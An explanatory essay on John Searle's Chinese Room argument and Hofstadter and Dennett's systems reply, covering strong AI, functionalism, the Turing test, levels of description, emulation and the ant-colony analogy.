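# Searle's Chinese Room and the charge that it confuses levels of description

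## Strong AI, programs and levels of description

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 to show that following a program is not the same as understanding. Searle thought that if someone carries out every step of a program without understanding what the steps are about, then nothing there understands. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed, because they thought understanding would belong to the whole arrangement rather than to the person inside who does the clerical work.

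### Strong and weak AI

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI, to which he had no objection, treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. A psychologist can write a program to sharpen a hypothesis about memory without claiming anything about what the computer knows. Strong AI is the claim that running the right program is enough for a computer to literally understand and have a mind. Searle also attributed to strong AI the claim that the program explains how people understand.

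The word "thereby" means that, according to strong AI, running the program with the right inputs and outputs is sufficient for having the mental state. It then cannot matter who or what runs the program, and a single case in which it runs without any understanding occurring would refute the claim. Even if the claim were refuted, machines might still be able to think. Searle himself answered yes to "Could a machine think?", on the ground that human beings are machines that think. The distinction between strong and weak AI also does not depend on how capable a computer is. A program might beat every living grandmaster, and one could still regard it as only a very good model of chess-playing.

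In this debate, a program is a set of rules that gives the next state and the output for each state the machine can be in and each input it can receive. Philosophers call the full list of rules a machine table. A realization is the physical thing or process that carries the program out. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, illustrates the difference with an AND gate, a component that outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. One of his gates consists of switches and an electromagnet. Another consists of a cat and three mice. When someone releases two of the mice, and only then, the cat strains at its leash hard enough to lift the gate holding back the third mouse, which can then reach some cheese. The two devices are computationally equivalent. Searle used the same freedom to choose materials for the opposite purpose. He cited the computer scientist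 Joseph Weizenbaum's demonstration that a computer can be built from toilet paper and small stones, and he took it as obvious that these are the wrong materials for a mind.

### The Turing test and functionalism

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that depends less on the meaning of "think". He started with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In today's usual version, a judge questions a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify the person.

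Whether any machine has passed the Turing test depends on the rules used. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They took ELIZA, Weizenbaum's rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. In a Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave 17 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones in 36 games, and were undecided in the other three. That is chance level, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely. Only one of their participants misidentified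 the language model, and they call the claims of success premature. This dispute over the rules hardly matters for Searle's argument, because he grants the program a perfect score and asks whether anything has understood.

Block gives an older reason to doubt that passing the Turing test amounts to intelligence. He imagines a test that lasts an hour. Typing speed and the number of keys are limited, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though unimaginably large. Programmers write one sensible reply to every possible opening message, in the style of Block's Aunt Bubbles, then one reply to every possible continuation, and so on. The machine finds the judge's words in the list and prints the reply stored with them. It would do as well as Aunt Bubbles herself, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a jukebox". Nobody could build this machine, but Block reads Turing as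 proposing what the word "intelligent" should mean, and a coherent description of an unintelligent machine that passes is enough to count against that proposal.

The jukebox lacks the right kind of organization between question and answer, and functionalism is the theory that locates the mind in that organization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Pain is a deliberately crude example. Bodily injury tends to cause it, and it tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for it to stop, anxiety and wincing. In people, some kind of neural activity may play that role. If a silicon state in an android played it, the android would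 be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, because many kinds of physical stuff could realize the same kind of mental state.

Strong AI is a form of functionalism in which the roles that define mental states are roles in a program. A person can be a functionalist without accepting strong AI. For example, a functionalist who thinks that the role of a belief about hamburgers includes being caused by hamburgers, through eyes and nose, has no reason to attribute such a belief to a program that only exchanges text.

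### Marks and what they mean

Intentionality is the property of a mental state of being about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, while free-floating anxiety, Searle's example of a state without intentionality, is about nothing in particular. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. Written words also have a sort of intentionality, since "Boston" refers to a city, but Block, following Searle and others, calls this kind derived because people gave the word its reference and could give it another. On this view, a thought about Boston is about Boston without anyone having assigned it that subject.

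Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. When Searle calls a program "formal", he means only that whoever runs it need only recognize symbols by their shapes. He writes that a computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4. Many of his opponents agree that programs operate on shapes alone. In the account of reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, mental symbols have both syntax and semantics, but the processes of reasoning respond only to the syntax. Searle and these opponents disagree about whether meaning can be present in a process that works this way.

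### One addition under three descriptions

A level of description is a way of describing events in one vocabulary, when the same events can also be described in others. A small example shows why this idea seems to help Hofstadter and Dennett, and why it need not trouble Searle.

Suppose a clerk knows two marks, 0 and 1, only as shapes and has never heard of numbers. She has two rows of marks, 0110 and 0111, one above the other, and a card with eight rules. She writes a 0 above the right-hand column and starts there. In each column, she looks at the upper mark, the lower mark and the mark above the column (the "carry in"), finds the matching rule, writes one mark underneath, and writes another (the "carry out") above the next column to the left.

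| Upper mark | Lower mark | Carry in | Mark to write | Carry out | Column where she uses it, from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | fourth |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | first |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | third |

The clerk ends with 1101. The same event can be described in three ways. Her hand left graphite on paper. She also applied rules four times, in a certain order. Someone who knows binary notation, in which the places from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, can also say that 0110 is 6, 0111 is 7 and 1101 is 13, and that the clerk's procedure has added 6 and 7.

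Using the arithmetical description, we can predict that with 0001 in the lower row the clerk will finish with 0111, without tracing any carries. The same arithmetic applies to an abacus, which works by quite different rules. We can also say that the clerk has produced the correct sum of 6 and 7, which we could not say if we described only the graphite marks. This is true of the whole procedure but not of any single step. Each step deals with one column, and she could get all four right without realizing that she was adding. Someone who looked for the addition in her beliefs or in the individual steps would not find it, but would be wrong to conclude that no addition had taken place. Hofstadter and Dennett argue that Searle makes this mistake about understanding.

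Searle can use the same clerk. Nothing on her card identifies the marks as numbers. The people who gave her the card supply that reading, and they could supply a different one. Engineers often let the leftmost of four places count as −8 to write negative numbers. Under that reading, 0110 and 0111 are still 6 and 7, but 1101 is −8 + 4 + 1, or −3, so the clerk has produced an error even though her pencil moved exactly as before. Block makes a similar point about a gate that outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts stands for 1, it is an AND gate. If 4 volts stands for 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

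Block uses a smaller adder, with four rules and no carry in, to explain how a process that runs on shapes can add. He describes two parallel mappings, one from marks to marks, which takes the pair "1", "1" to "10", and one from numbers to numbers, which takes one and one to two. The designer has found a physical arrangement in which the first mapping mirrors the second in every case, including those nobody tries. This limits the freedom of interpretation, since most arrangements of matter don't mirror addition in this way, although philosophers dispute whether it makes the arithmetical level a plain fact about the desk. Block adds in passing that people could serve as the gates of his adder.

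Searle accepts that there are levels of description, and says that human beings have one at which they are running any number of programs. He also allows that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", while denying it any intentionality, so he could presumably count the clerk's whole procedure as adding without conceding that it involves understanding. The example does less to settle the dispute than either side might like, because adding may consist entirely in getting from the right inputs to the right outputs in an orderly way. The two sides disagree about whether understanding consists entirely in this too.

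### Machines inside machines

In the clerk's case the higher level was a sum, but it can also be a whole machine. Emulation means running a program that makes one computer do, step for step, what another computer would do. For example, a Mac can emulate a Windows PC that has a different kind of processor. The emulator, an ordinary Mac program, fetches an instruction written for the PC's processor, works out how that processor would have changed the PC's memory, and makes the corresponding change in a reserved part of the Mac's memory. Then it fetches the next instruction. This lets Windows software run on the Mac without a physical PC.

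A PC emulated in this way is a virtual machine, which is a machine created by a running program and has states and abilities of its own. Some things are true of it but false of its host. For example, it can crash while the Mac keeps running, and it may have 2 gigabytes of memory when the Mac has 16. But it is not an extra piece of hardware, and it stops existing when the emulator stops. A person can also be the host. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are moves in a game. This raises the question of whether the operator is playing chess or something else is.

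### Before the Chinese Room

Before Searle, others had also imagined the inner workings of a supposed thinking machine and denied or doubted that they amounted to a mind. In the *Monadology*, Leibniz imagined such a machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, supposed that a billion Chinese citizens with two-way radios ran an artificial body for an hour, each responsible for one line of a machine table that describes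 you. (Many retellings, unlike Block's text, make each citizen a neuron.) He was concerned with felt experience rather than the understanding of language. He doubted that the assembled nation would feel anything, and he placed the burden of argument on the functionalists, whose theory implies that it would.

A defender of levels can make the same objection to the mill, the stadium and the nation, that the observer has judged the whole by inspecting its parts. Unlike the stadium and the nation, Searle's room has only one worker, who does every step himself and can be asked what he understood.

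## Searle's argument that following a program is not understanding

Searle modelled the program in his room on programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script, a stored account of how a familiar kind of situation normally goes. Schank and Abelson wrote that a program called SAM could use scripts "to understand". A script for restaurants let SAM fill in what a story left out. In one story, John went to a restaurant and ordered a hot dog, with no mention of a chair. When asked whether John sat down, SAM printed "Probably".

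Searle gives two stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In one, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, he is very pleased with it and gives the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but readers will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, and Schank's machines could do the same. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI conclude that the machine literally understands the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how people understand it. He attacks both claims, though he notes that he is not attributing them to Schank. He also writes that his arguments don't depend on the details of Schank's programs and would apply to ELIZA or any other computer simulation of a mental process.

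### Three batches of Chinese

Searle tests a theory of how all minds work by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He therefore puts himself in the computer's place, as the man in the room. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could even tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles.

The people outside first give the man a large batch of Chinese writing. Then they give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect it to the other two and tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He fully understands the rules, which identify the Chinese symbols only by shape. The people outside have names for all these things, but the man never hears them.

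| What the man handles | What the people outside call it | Example from the restaurant stories |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | the script | what usually happens in restaurants |
| Second batch of Chinese | the story | the burned hamburger |
| Third batch of Chinese | the questions | "Did the man eat the hamburger?" |
| Chinese symbols he hands back | the answers | "No, he did not." |
| Rules in English | the program | – |

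Eventually the man follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of the stories.

The first batch gives the man the same background information about restaurants that Schank's machine had, in writing he cannot read, so nobody can object that he fails to understand because he is missing some of the data. Searle's later versions leave this batch out and have baskets of symbols and a rule book. In Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), the man receives a question in symbols about his favourite colour. He hands back symbols meaning that it is blue, but that he also likes green a lot, without knowing that the exchange is about colours.

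### The same man reading English

The people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, and he answers these as well as any other native speaker would. To someone reading the answers, the English and Chinese ones are equally good. The English stories work like the control condition in an experiment, since the same man answers both sets of questions. The difference, Searle says, is that he knows what the English words mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean.

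This comparison also lets Searle avoid defining understanding. He agreed with his critics that understanding comes in many degrees and kinds, and that whether to apply the word is sometimes a matter of decision. He understands English, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. His argument needs only some clear cases where the word applies and some where it does not. He counts the computer among the latter, saying it lacks even the partial understanding he would have of a story in German.

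People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thinks they are speaking metaphorically, because we readily extend our own purposes to our tools. If supporters of strong AI meant only that a computer understands stories the way a door understands instructions, he would see nothing worth discussing. But he cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, as claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

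The English stories also bear on the claim that the program explains human understanding. When the man answers in Chinese, he runs the whole program without understanding, so Searle concludes that the program is not sufficient for understanding. When the man answers in English, he does understand, and Searle sees no reason to think that the man does this by running a program on uninterpreted symbols. Searle is more cautious here, admitting that he has not disproved the idea that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, and that a program like Schank's might be part of the explanation. He is right to be cautious, because the man could not tell by introspection whether his brain was running such a program as he read.

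### From the man to the computer

Searle's case against the claim that the machine understands has six steps.

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. The man can run this program by hand, whatever it is.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
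5. So no computer understands Chinese merely by running this program.
6. So strong AI is false.

Searle needs the premise in step 4 because one man's failure to understand does not by itself show that no computer understands by running this program. In the 1980 paper he gives the premise only part of a sentence, writing that "the computer has nothing more than I have". In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), he says more carefully that no digital computer has anything that the man lacks "just by virtue of running a program". This restricts the premise to what the program contributes. A computer has wires that the man lacks, but according to strong AI the wires do not matter.

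The premise is plausible if "the computer" means whatever carries out the instructions. But a computer also includes a memory and a stored program, which in the room are on paper around the man. Searle therefore has to assume either that the man corresponds to the whole computer or that the paper makes no difference to whether there is any understanding. Hofstadter and Dennett accept step 3 but deny this assumption, and Searle answers by having the man memorize everything.

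The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter version of the argument. If strong AI is true, then any system that runs a certain program comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. This version does not state step 4, but it assumes that Searle is the system that runs the program, when he might be only part of it. The encyclopedia notes that the argument's success depends on what exactly would acquire the understanding. Schank was inconsistent about this, attributing understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in its text.

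Step 2 covers every program. Searle argues that a person could follow any formal rules a programmer writes without understanding anything, so a better program would not help. This goes further than the point that two machines can give the same answers by different methods, as Block's jukebox and Aunt Bubbles would. He also applies the argument beyond language. In a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books of *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Hofstadter and Dennett, he writes that he could follow a program that simulates thirst and still not feel thirsty.

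### The derivation from axioms

In 1984 Searle also presented the argument as a short derivation. The version that Searle published in *Scientific American* in 1990 starts from three axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.

He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them. If a program were sufficient for a mind like ours, it would also be sufficient for the semantic contents such a mind has. But a program consists only of syntax, and by the third axiom, syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

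Axiom 1 is the familiar point that programs are formal. For axiom 2, Searle gives examples such as thinking about Kansas City or wishing for a cold beer. Even if these thoughts occur to him as strings of words, the strings alone do not make them about Kansas City or beer. In his 1980 paper, Searle also argues that people can express the belief that it is raining in sentences of many shapes, in many languages, so the shape of a sentence cannot determine which belief it is.

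Most opponents can accept these two axioms, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Searle has described its status in different ways. In 1984 he called it a "conceptual truth" and wrote that the point of the Chinese Room was to remind us of something we knew all along. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he called it a "simple logical truth". In the *Scientific American* article he introduced it as what the room demonstrated, and added that "at one level" it is true by definition.

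If Searle's axiom that syntax does not guarantee semantics is true by definition, the room only illustrates it. But definitions can establish only that the words "syntax" and "semantics" mean different things. To show that something can have the right syntax without semantics, Searle needs a case, and he offers the room as one. The man has all the syntax he needs for a conversation in Chinese, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. If nothing else in the room understands it either, the room has syntax without semantics, and one such case is enough to establish the axiom.

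But that "if" is step 4 again. Someone who thinks that the man and his papers together understand Chinese will deny that the room has syntax without semantics, and so will not accept it as support for the axiom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, by Larry Hauser, says it is unfortunate that most discussion has stayed with the story, since intuitions about it seem deadlocked, and suggests that the derivation deserves closer attention. The derivation mentions neither the man nor the room, but as long as its third axiom rests on the story, people will disagree about the axiom for the same reasons they disagree about the story.

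Searle also defends the axiom without relying on the man's ignorance. Suppose the man decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone watching through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle argues that the symbols have no semantics of their own, because there is no limit to the interpretations people can assign to them. The clerk's 1101, which can be read as 13 or −3, is a small example. Opponents can object that a long conversation in Chinese is unlikely to also make sense as a game of chess.

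### Simulation and duplication

A computer can simulate a rainstorm by calculating the sequence of states the storm would go through. Searle points out that nobody expects this simulation to drench them, or a simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He later added that a simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza. Simulating a process reproduces its formal pattern, but duplicating it requires producing its effects, and Searle sees no reason why understanding should be the only process for which the pattern is enough.

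His review in The New York Review of Books applies this to thirst. Renin from the kidneys leads to the production of angiotensin, which reaches the hypothalamus in the brain and sets off neuron firings. As far as Searle knew, these firings were a large part of the cause of thirst. A computer could simulate the whole sequence and then print "Boy, am I thirsty!", and he thinks we would not have the slightest reason to believe it. This argument does not need step 4, because it involves no man whose ignorance has to stand for anything else's.

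The rainstorm analogy has a different weakness, because simulating some things does produce the real thing. A program that simulates the clerk with her card does add 6 and 7. Searle quotes a question from *The Mind's I*: "Is mentality like milk or like a song?" Simulating a cow yields no milk, but a song is still the same song when a machine plays it. The rainstorm shows that simulation is often not duplication, but it does not show that understanding is more like milk than like a song. Understanding might also differ from thirst in this respect.

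Searle considers one reason for treating the mind differently from the weather, which is that brains and computers both process information. He replies that "information" is ambiguous. A person doing arithmetic processes information in a sense that involves knowing what the numerals stand for, and a computer does not process information in that sense. A computer does process information in a second sense, but so do stomachs, thermostats and rainstorms, since we can describe each of them as turning an input into an output. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the phrase "information processing" alone, but it does not refute the functionalist view that a mind has a particular kind of organization, which stomachs lack.

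### Causal powers

Searle compares understanding to milk because he thinks mental states are biological products of the brain. He uses "causal powers" to mean whatever the brain does physically to produce them. He argues that a program as such has only one causal power, which is to produce its own next stage when a machine runs it. Anything else the machine does, such as giving off heat, is due to its physical makeup, which strong AI considers irrelevant.

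Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and concludes that anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. He compares this to a diesel engine that drives a car at 75 miles an hour, as a petrol engine does. The diesel engine must have at least an equivalent power output, but it need not work in the same way. Similarly, if Martians had mental states but only green slime in their heads, the slime would need the relevant causal powers. Searle also concludes that an artificial brain could not get these powers just by running a program, and that our own brains do not produce minds solely by running one.

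Searle rightly calls the requirement of equivalent powers trivial, since whatever produces an effect must be able to produce it. The requirement does not specify which properties of the brain matter. Searle can describe part of the chain of causes behind thirst, but he has nothing comparable for understanding a story. Without such an account, nobody can check whether a given machine has the right powers. In 1980 he nevertheless wrote that stones and toilet paper are the wrong kind of stuff. Ten years later he wrote only that a system made of "silicon, beer cans or whatever" would need the relevant powers, which is as much as his axioms support.

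Searle also accuses strong AI of dualism, because its supporters think that what is mental about the mind has no essential connection with the brain. He does not mean that they believe in souls. They could answer that addition has no essential connection with any particular physical system either, since a clerk, an abacus or a calculator can do it. Nobody concludes from this that addition happens outside the physical world.

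### What Searle does not claim

Searle's conclusion is narrower than the claim that computers cannot think. He grants that human beings are thinking machines, and says that a machine we built could also think if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours. A machine with a different chemistry might think too, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll, but he regards this as an empirical question. He even accepts that digital computers can think, because brains think and can be described as running programs. He considers this sense of "digital computer" uninteresting. It also applies to his pen, which can be described as running the program "Stay there". He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

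Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program must think, so someone can deny it and still accept that some computers think for other reasons. In 1990 Searle wrote that his computers give off heat and make a humming noise, and that there is no logically compelling reason why they could not also give off consciousness. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but said the Chinese Room was not meant to refute it.

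Searle does not always keep to this limit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to use "strong AI" both for the claim that computers really do think and for the claim that thought is essentially just computation. Refuting the second claim does not show that no computer thinks. This is a fair criticism of Searle's statement that Schank's computer "understands nothing of any stories". Steps 1 to 5, if sound, show that the program did not make the computer understand. To conclude that it understood nothing, Searle also has to assume that its hardware did not produce any understanding. The thought experiment does not establish this assumption, although it is easy to believe of a computer at Yale in the 1970s.

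## Hofstadter and Dennett's reply that Searle looks at the wrong level

Searle presented the Chinese Room to several people working in AI before he published it, and he labelled their objections by where he had heard them. The systems reply came from Berkeley. As Searle reports it, the whole system understands the story, even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not. The system also includes a large ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and "data banks" of Chinese symbols.

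People who give this reply accept step 3 of Searle's argument, that the man does not understand Chinese. They reject step 4, that the computer has nothing relevant that he lacks, because they think he corresponds only to its processor.

Someone could also reply that the man does understand Chinese, but without knowing it. *Responding to Searle*, part of a textbook account of AI and philosophy, compares him with a person who plays chess under post-hypnotic suggestion and has no conscious knowledge of the rules. But a computer would then have, at best, the same odd kind of understanding, and the textbook calls this "a hollow victory". Supporters of the systems reply avoid this problem because they attribute ordinary understanding to something other than the man.

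Searle wrote that he was almost embarrassed to answer them. They claimed that a person might not understand Chinese while "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" did, and he found it hard to see how anyone not in the grip of an ideology could believe this. Hofstadter and Dennett believed it, or at least thought Searle had given no reason to reject it.

### The commentaries of 1980

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article with more than two dozen commentaries. In one of them, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) called the Chinese Room an intuition pump, his term for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuition. He also claimed that he understands English and his brain does not, a claim he and Searle were still arguing over two years later.

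Dennett meant that it is the person who understands English, and that the parts of the brain that process sentences make this possible without understanding English themselves. A scientist who found that one of those parts didn't understand English would learn nothing about whether Dennett does. If the man in the room is like one of those parts, we can't conclude from his ignorance of Chinese that the system doesn't understand it.

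Dennett's example shows that a whole can understand even when a part does not, but it gives no reason to think that the room understands Chinese. We already know that Dennett understands English, so we won't doubt it if we can't find that understanding in his neurons, but we don't know in advance that the room understands Chinese.

Hofstadter's commentary, "Reductionism and Religion", is angrier, but it contains more of an argument for understanding in the system. Hofstadter admits that he shares Searle's puzzlement about how a mind could come out of brain cells. But it does, however absurd that seems, so he thinks Searle cannot dismiss a conscious network of water pipes just by calling it absurd. He then argues, roughly, that there is no intentionality at the level of particles, whose behavior follows rules and is in that sense formal. Since brains consist of particles and have intentionality,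 he concludes that intentionality can come out of formal processes.

Hofstadter acknowledges that he has added a premise, that physical processes are formal. Searle has good reason to reject it. A formal process in Searle's sense stays the same whether someone carries it out in silicon, water or ink. Fire also obeys physical laws, but we cannot produce a fire by carrying out the right steps in ink. Hofstadter's argument does establish that blind rule-following at a low level does not rule out understanding at a higher level, since the brain has both. To support strong AI, he would also need to show that any realization of the right program would produce understanding as neurons do.

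Hofstadter also suspected that Searle had not grasped an idea familiar to programmers, that some programs run on top of other programs, which in turn run on hardware. In 1981 he and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in *The Mind's I* and made this idea central to the commentary that followed it, headed "Reflections".

### The gap in complexity

Hofstadter and Dennett begin by objecting to the picture of a man in a room with some papers. They say the reader first imagines someone working by hand through an existing program, which can answer a few sorts of questions about a few subjects. Even this would take days, weeks or months of extreme boredom. Searle then asks the reader to imagine a program that passes the Turing test, but doesn't mention how much more it would have to contain, so they argue that the reader draws a conclusion about an enormous program while still picturing the small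 one.

Hofstadter and Dennett estimate that the rules in Searle's room would probably fill millions of pages, if not billions. Reading a billion pages once, at one page a second and without sleep, would take a person nearly 32 years. The pages would have to encode whatever enables a person to respond sensibly to anything anyone might write, including jokes, insults and questions about the previous answer. Hofstadter and Dennett think that someone who kept this in mind would realize that "nearly all of the understanding" must lie in the symbols on paper and almost none in the man.

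This last remark is careless, because a billion pages on a shelf do not understand anything, just as the clerk's card does not add until she uses it. It also conflicts with their own view that the understanding belongs to the whole system. They would have done better to say that the paper contains nearly everything that determines how good the answers are. The man only matches shapes, which a simple machine could do.

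Size alone does not bring understanding. Block's jukebox would be far bigger than any program a person could write, but its size doesn't make it seem intelligent. Hofstadter and Dennett can accept this, since they say minds exist only where there are "sophisticated representational systems", and a list of stored replies is not one. Their point about complexity is therefore best taken as a point about evidence. People form their impression of the room from a case that is too small and too simple, so the impression, though it might be correct, is a poor guide to a case that nobody can picture.

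### Two points of view

To make the system easier to imagine, Hofstadter and Dennett suppose that the Chinese speaker whom the program simulates is a woman. They call the man "Searle's demon", meaning the agent who carries out the program's steps. From the man's point of view, someone hands him meaningless marks and he looks up what to do with them, but from the woman's point of view, someone asks her about a story and she answers.

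Searle insists that we consult only the man and ignore whatever the woman says in Chinese about what she understands. Hofstadter and Dennett say that this amounts to claiming there is only one point of view, and that Searle's description of the room makes the claim look better than it is. We identify more easily with the man, who is our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed, than with a woman who gives one answer a century in marks we cannot read. Hofstadter and Dennett change the material, size and speed of the simulation to show how much our sympathies depend on such details.

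Searle's own example of a favourite colour makes the idea of a second point of view more concrete. The symbols that leave the room mean that the speaker likes blue best and green a lot, but the man inside may prefer red. If the answer expresses anyone's preference, it is not his. The same goes for everything else in a long Chinese conversation, including the speaker's opinions, memories and sense of humour, which together show a character distinct from the man's.

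Hofstadter and Dennett assume something Searle disputes when they write that the man and the woman are "equally capable of articulating their views" on what they are experiencing. Searle grants that suitable Chinese sentences come out of the room, but not that they express anyone's views. A novelist can also create a character with firm opinions about colours, though no such person exists. Searle may be wrong to think that the woman is no more real than a character in a novel, but describing her as having a point of view does not show that he is wrong.

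### A colony that talks

Hofstadter's clearest picture of a higher-level subject is "Prelude... Ant Fugue", a dialogue from his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that was reprinted in *The Mind's I*. Causal Map's *The Chinese Room, the Stochastic Parrot and the Anthill* (2026) compares the book's ant colony with Searle's room and calls the book, among other things, a refutation of Searle's argument. The book appeared in 1979, a year before Searle's article, so it cannot be a reply to him, but it does contain the idea on which Hofstadter's reply depends.

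In the dialogue, an anteater describes his conversations with Aunt Hillary, who is an ant colony. He draws trails in moist ground with a stick. The ants follow the trails and gradually form new ones, and when a new trail is complete, he reads it as her reply. Each ant responds only to the ants and traces near it, and none knows that a conversation is going on.

Hofstadter puts several levels between the ants and Aunt Hillary. Ants form teams, some of which last long enough to carry ants with a particular skill to where the colony needs them, and then break up. Hofstadter calls these teams signals. Patterns of signals make up symbols, which stand for things in the colony's surroundings and can trigger one another. (In this dialogue a symbol is an active part of the colony, unlike a mark that someone pushes around.) To explain what Aunt Hillary thinks, the anteater has to talk about her symbols.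 A complete record of where each ant walked would not describe her, even though it would omit nothing in the colony.

Two details of the story show that Aunt Hillary is neither an ant nor simply all the ants. The anteater eats ants but says he is on excellent terms with colonies. The ants that make up Aunt Hillary also once made up another colony, a mathematician and musician named Fermant. A flood scattered the ants and destroyed their organization, so Fermant ceased to exist even though the ants survived. Most of them later regrouped into Aunt Hillary, who has nothing in common with him. For Hofstadter, a higher-level subject exists because its lower-level parts have a certain organization over time, and it lasts only as long as that organization does.

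On this view, if there is a subject in the Chinese Room, the man plays the role of one ant, or of all the ants. Asking him whether he understands Chinese would be like asking an ant about Aunt Hillary's opinions. The dialogue illustrates Hofstadter's claim but cannot be evidence for it, since Aunt Hillary can talk only because Hofstadter wrote her lines. Real colonies find food and move nests without any ant directing the work, but they don't hold conversations.

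### Sealed levels

The "Reflections" also explain why the man would not notice the woman if she existed. Hofstadter and Dennett give the example of a Sigma-5 computer emulating a DEC PDP-10. Users of the emulated machine cannot tell it from a real PDP-10. Programmers can stack more virtual machines on top of the emulated one, with a physical machine at the bottom.

Hofstadter and Dennett describe the levels in such a stack as sealed off from each other. In the earlier example of a Mac emulating a PC, the Mac's processor works the same way whether the emulated PC is running a spreadsheet or a game. Engineers keep the levels apart deliberately, because a program is easier to write and trust when it doesn't depend on details of the machinery below it. Hofstadter and Dennett say the man and the Chinese speaker are sealed off from each other in the same way. The man works on the marks one at a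 time and has no access to what they mean together. The two would need an interpreter to talk to each other.

If this is right, the man would not understand Chinese whether or not the system did. Searle expects him not to understand because nothing in the room does, while Hofstadter and Dennett expect the same because he occupies a lower level than whatever does understand. His ignorance therefore cannot count in favour of either side. It does refute the version of strong AI in which whatever carries out the program's steps comes to understand Chinese, but Hofstadter and Dennett do not hold that version.

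Hofstadter and Dennett also distinguish simulation from emulation, which helps their case less. They say that a simulation of a hurricane or an election is almost always approximate, while the emulation of one computer by another is exact in a deep sense. A program can copy a PDP-10 exactly because what makes it a PDP-10, for its users, is how it gets from one state to the next, and a program can reproduce that completely. A hurricane also has wind, which a program does not reproduce. This difference might explain why running a program for understanding could produce real understanding, although running a program for a storm does not produce a storm. But it explains this only if minds are like the PDP-10 in this respect, which proponents of strong AI claim and Searle denies.

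### Learning a second language

Hofstadter and Dennett contrast the man's position with that of someone who really learns Chinese. They ask the reader to imagine teaching a class in China while thinking entirely in English. At the last moment, rules convert each English thought into instructions for moving the mouth in ways that seem meaningless to the teacher. When the pupils speak, other rules turn their strange noises back into English. Hofstadter and Dennett ask whether the teacher would feel that he was speaking Chinese, and whether anyone could speak a language well this way.

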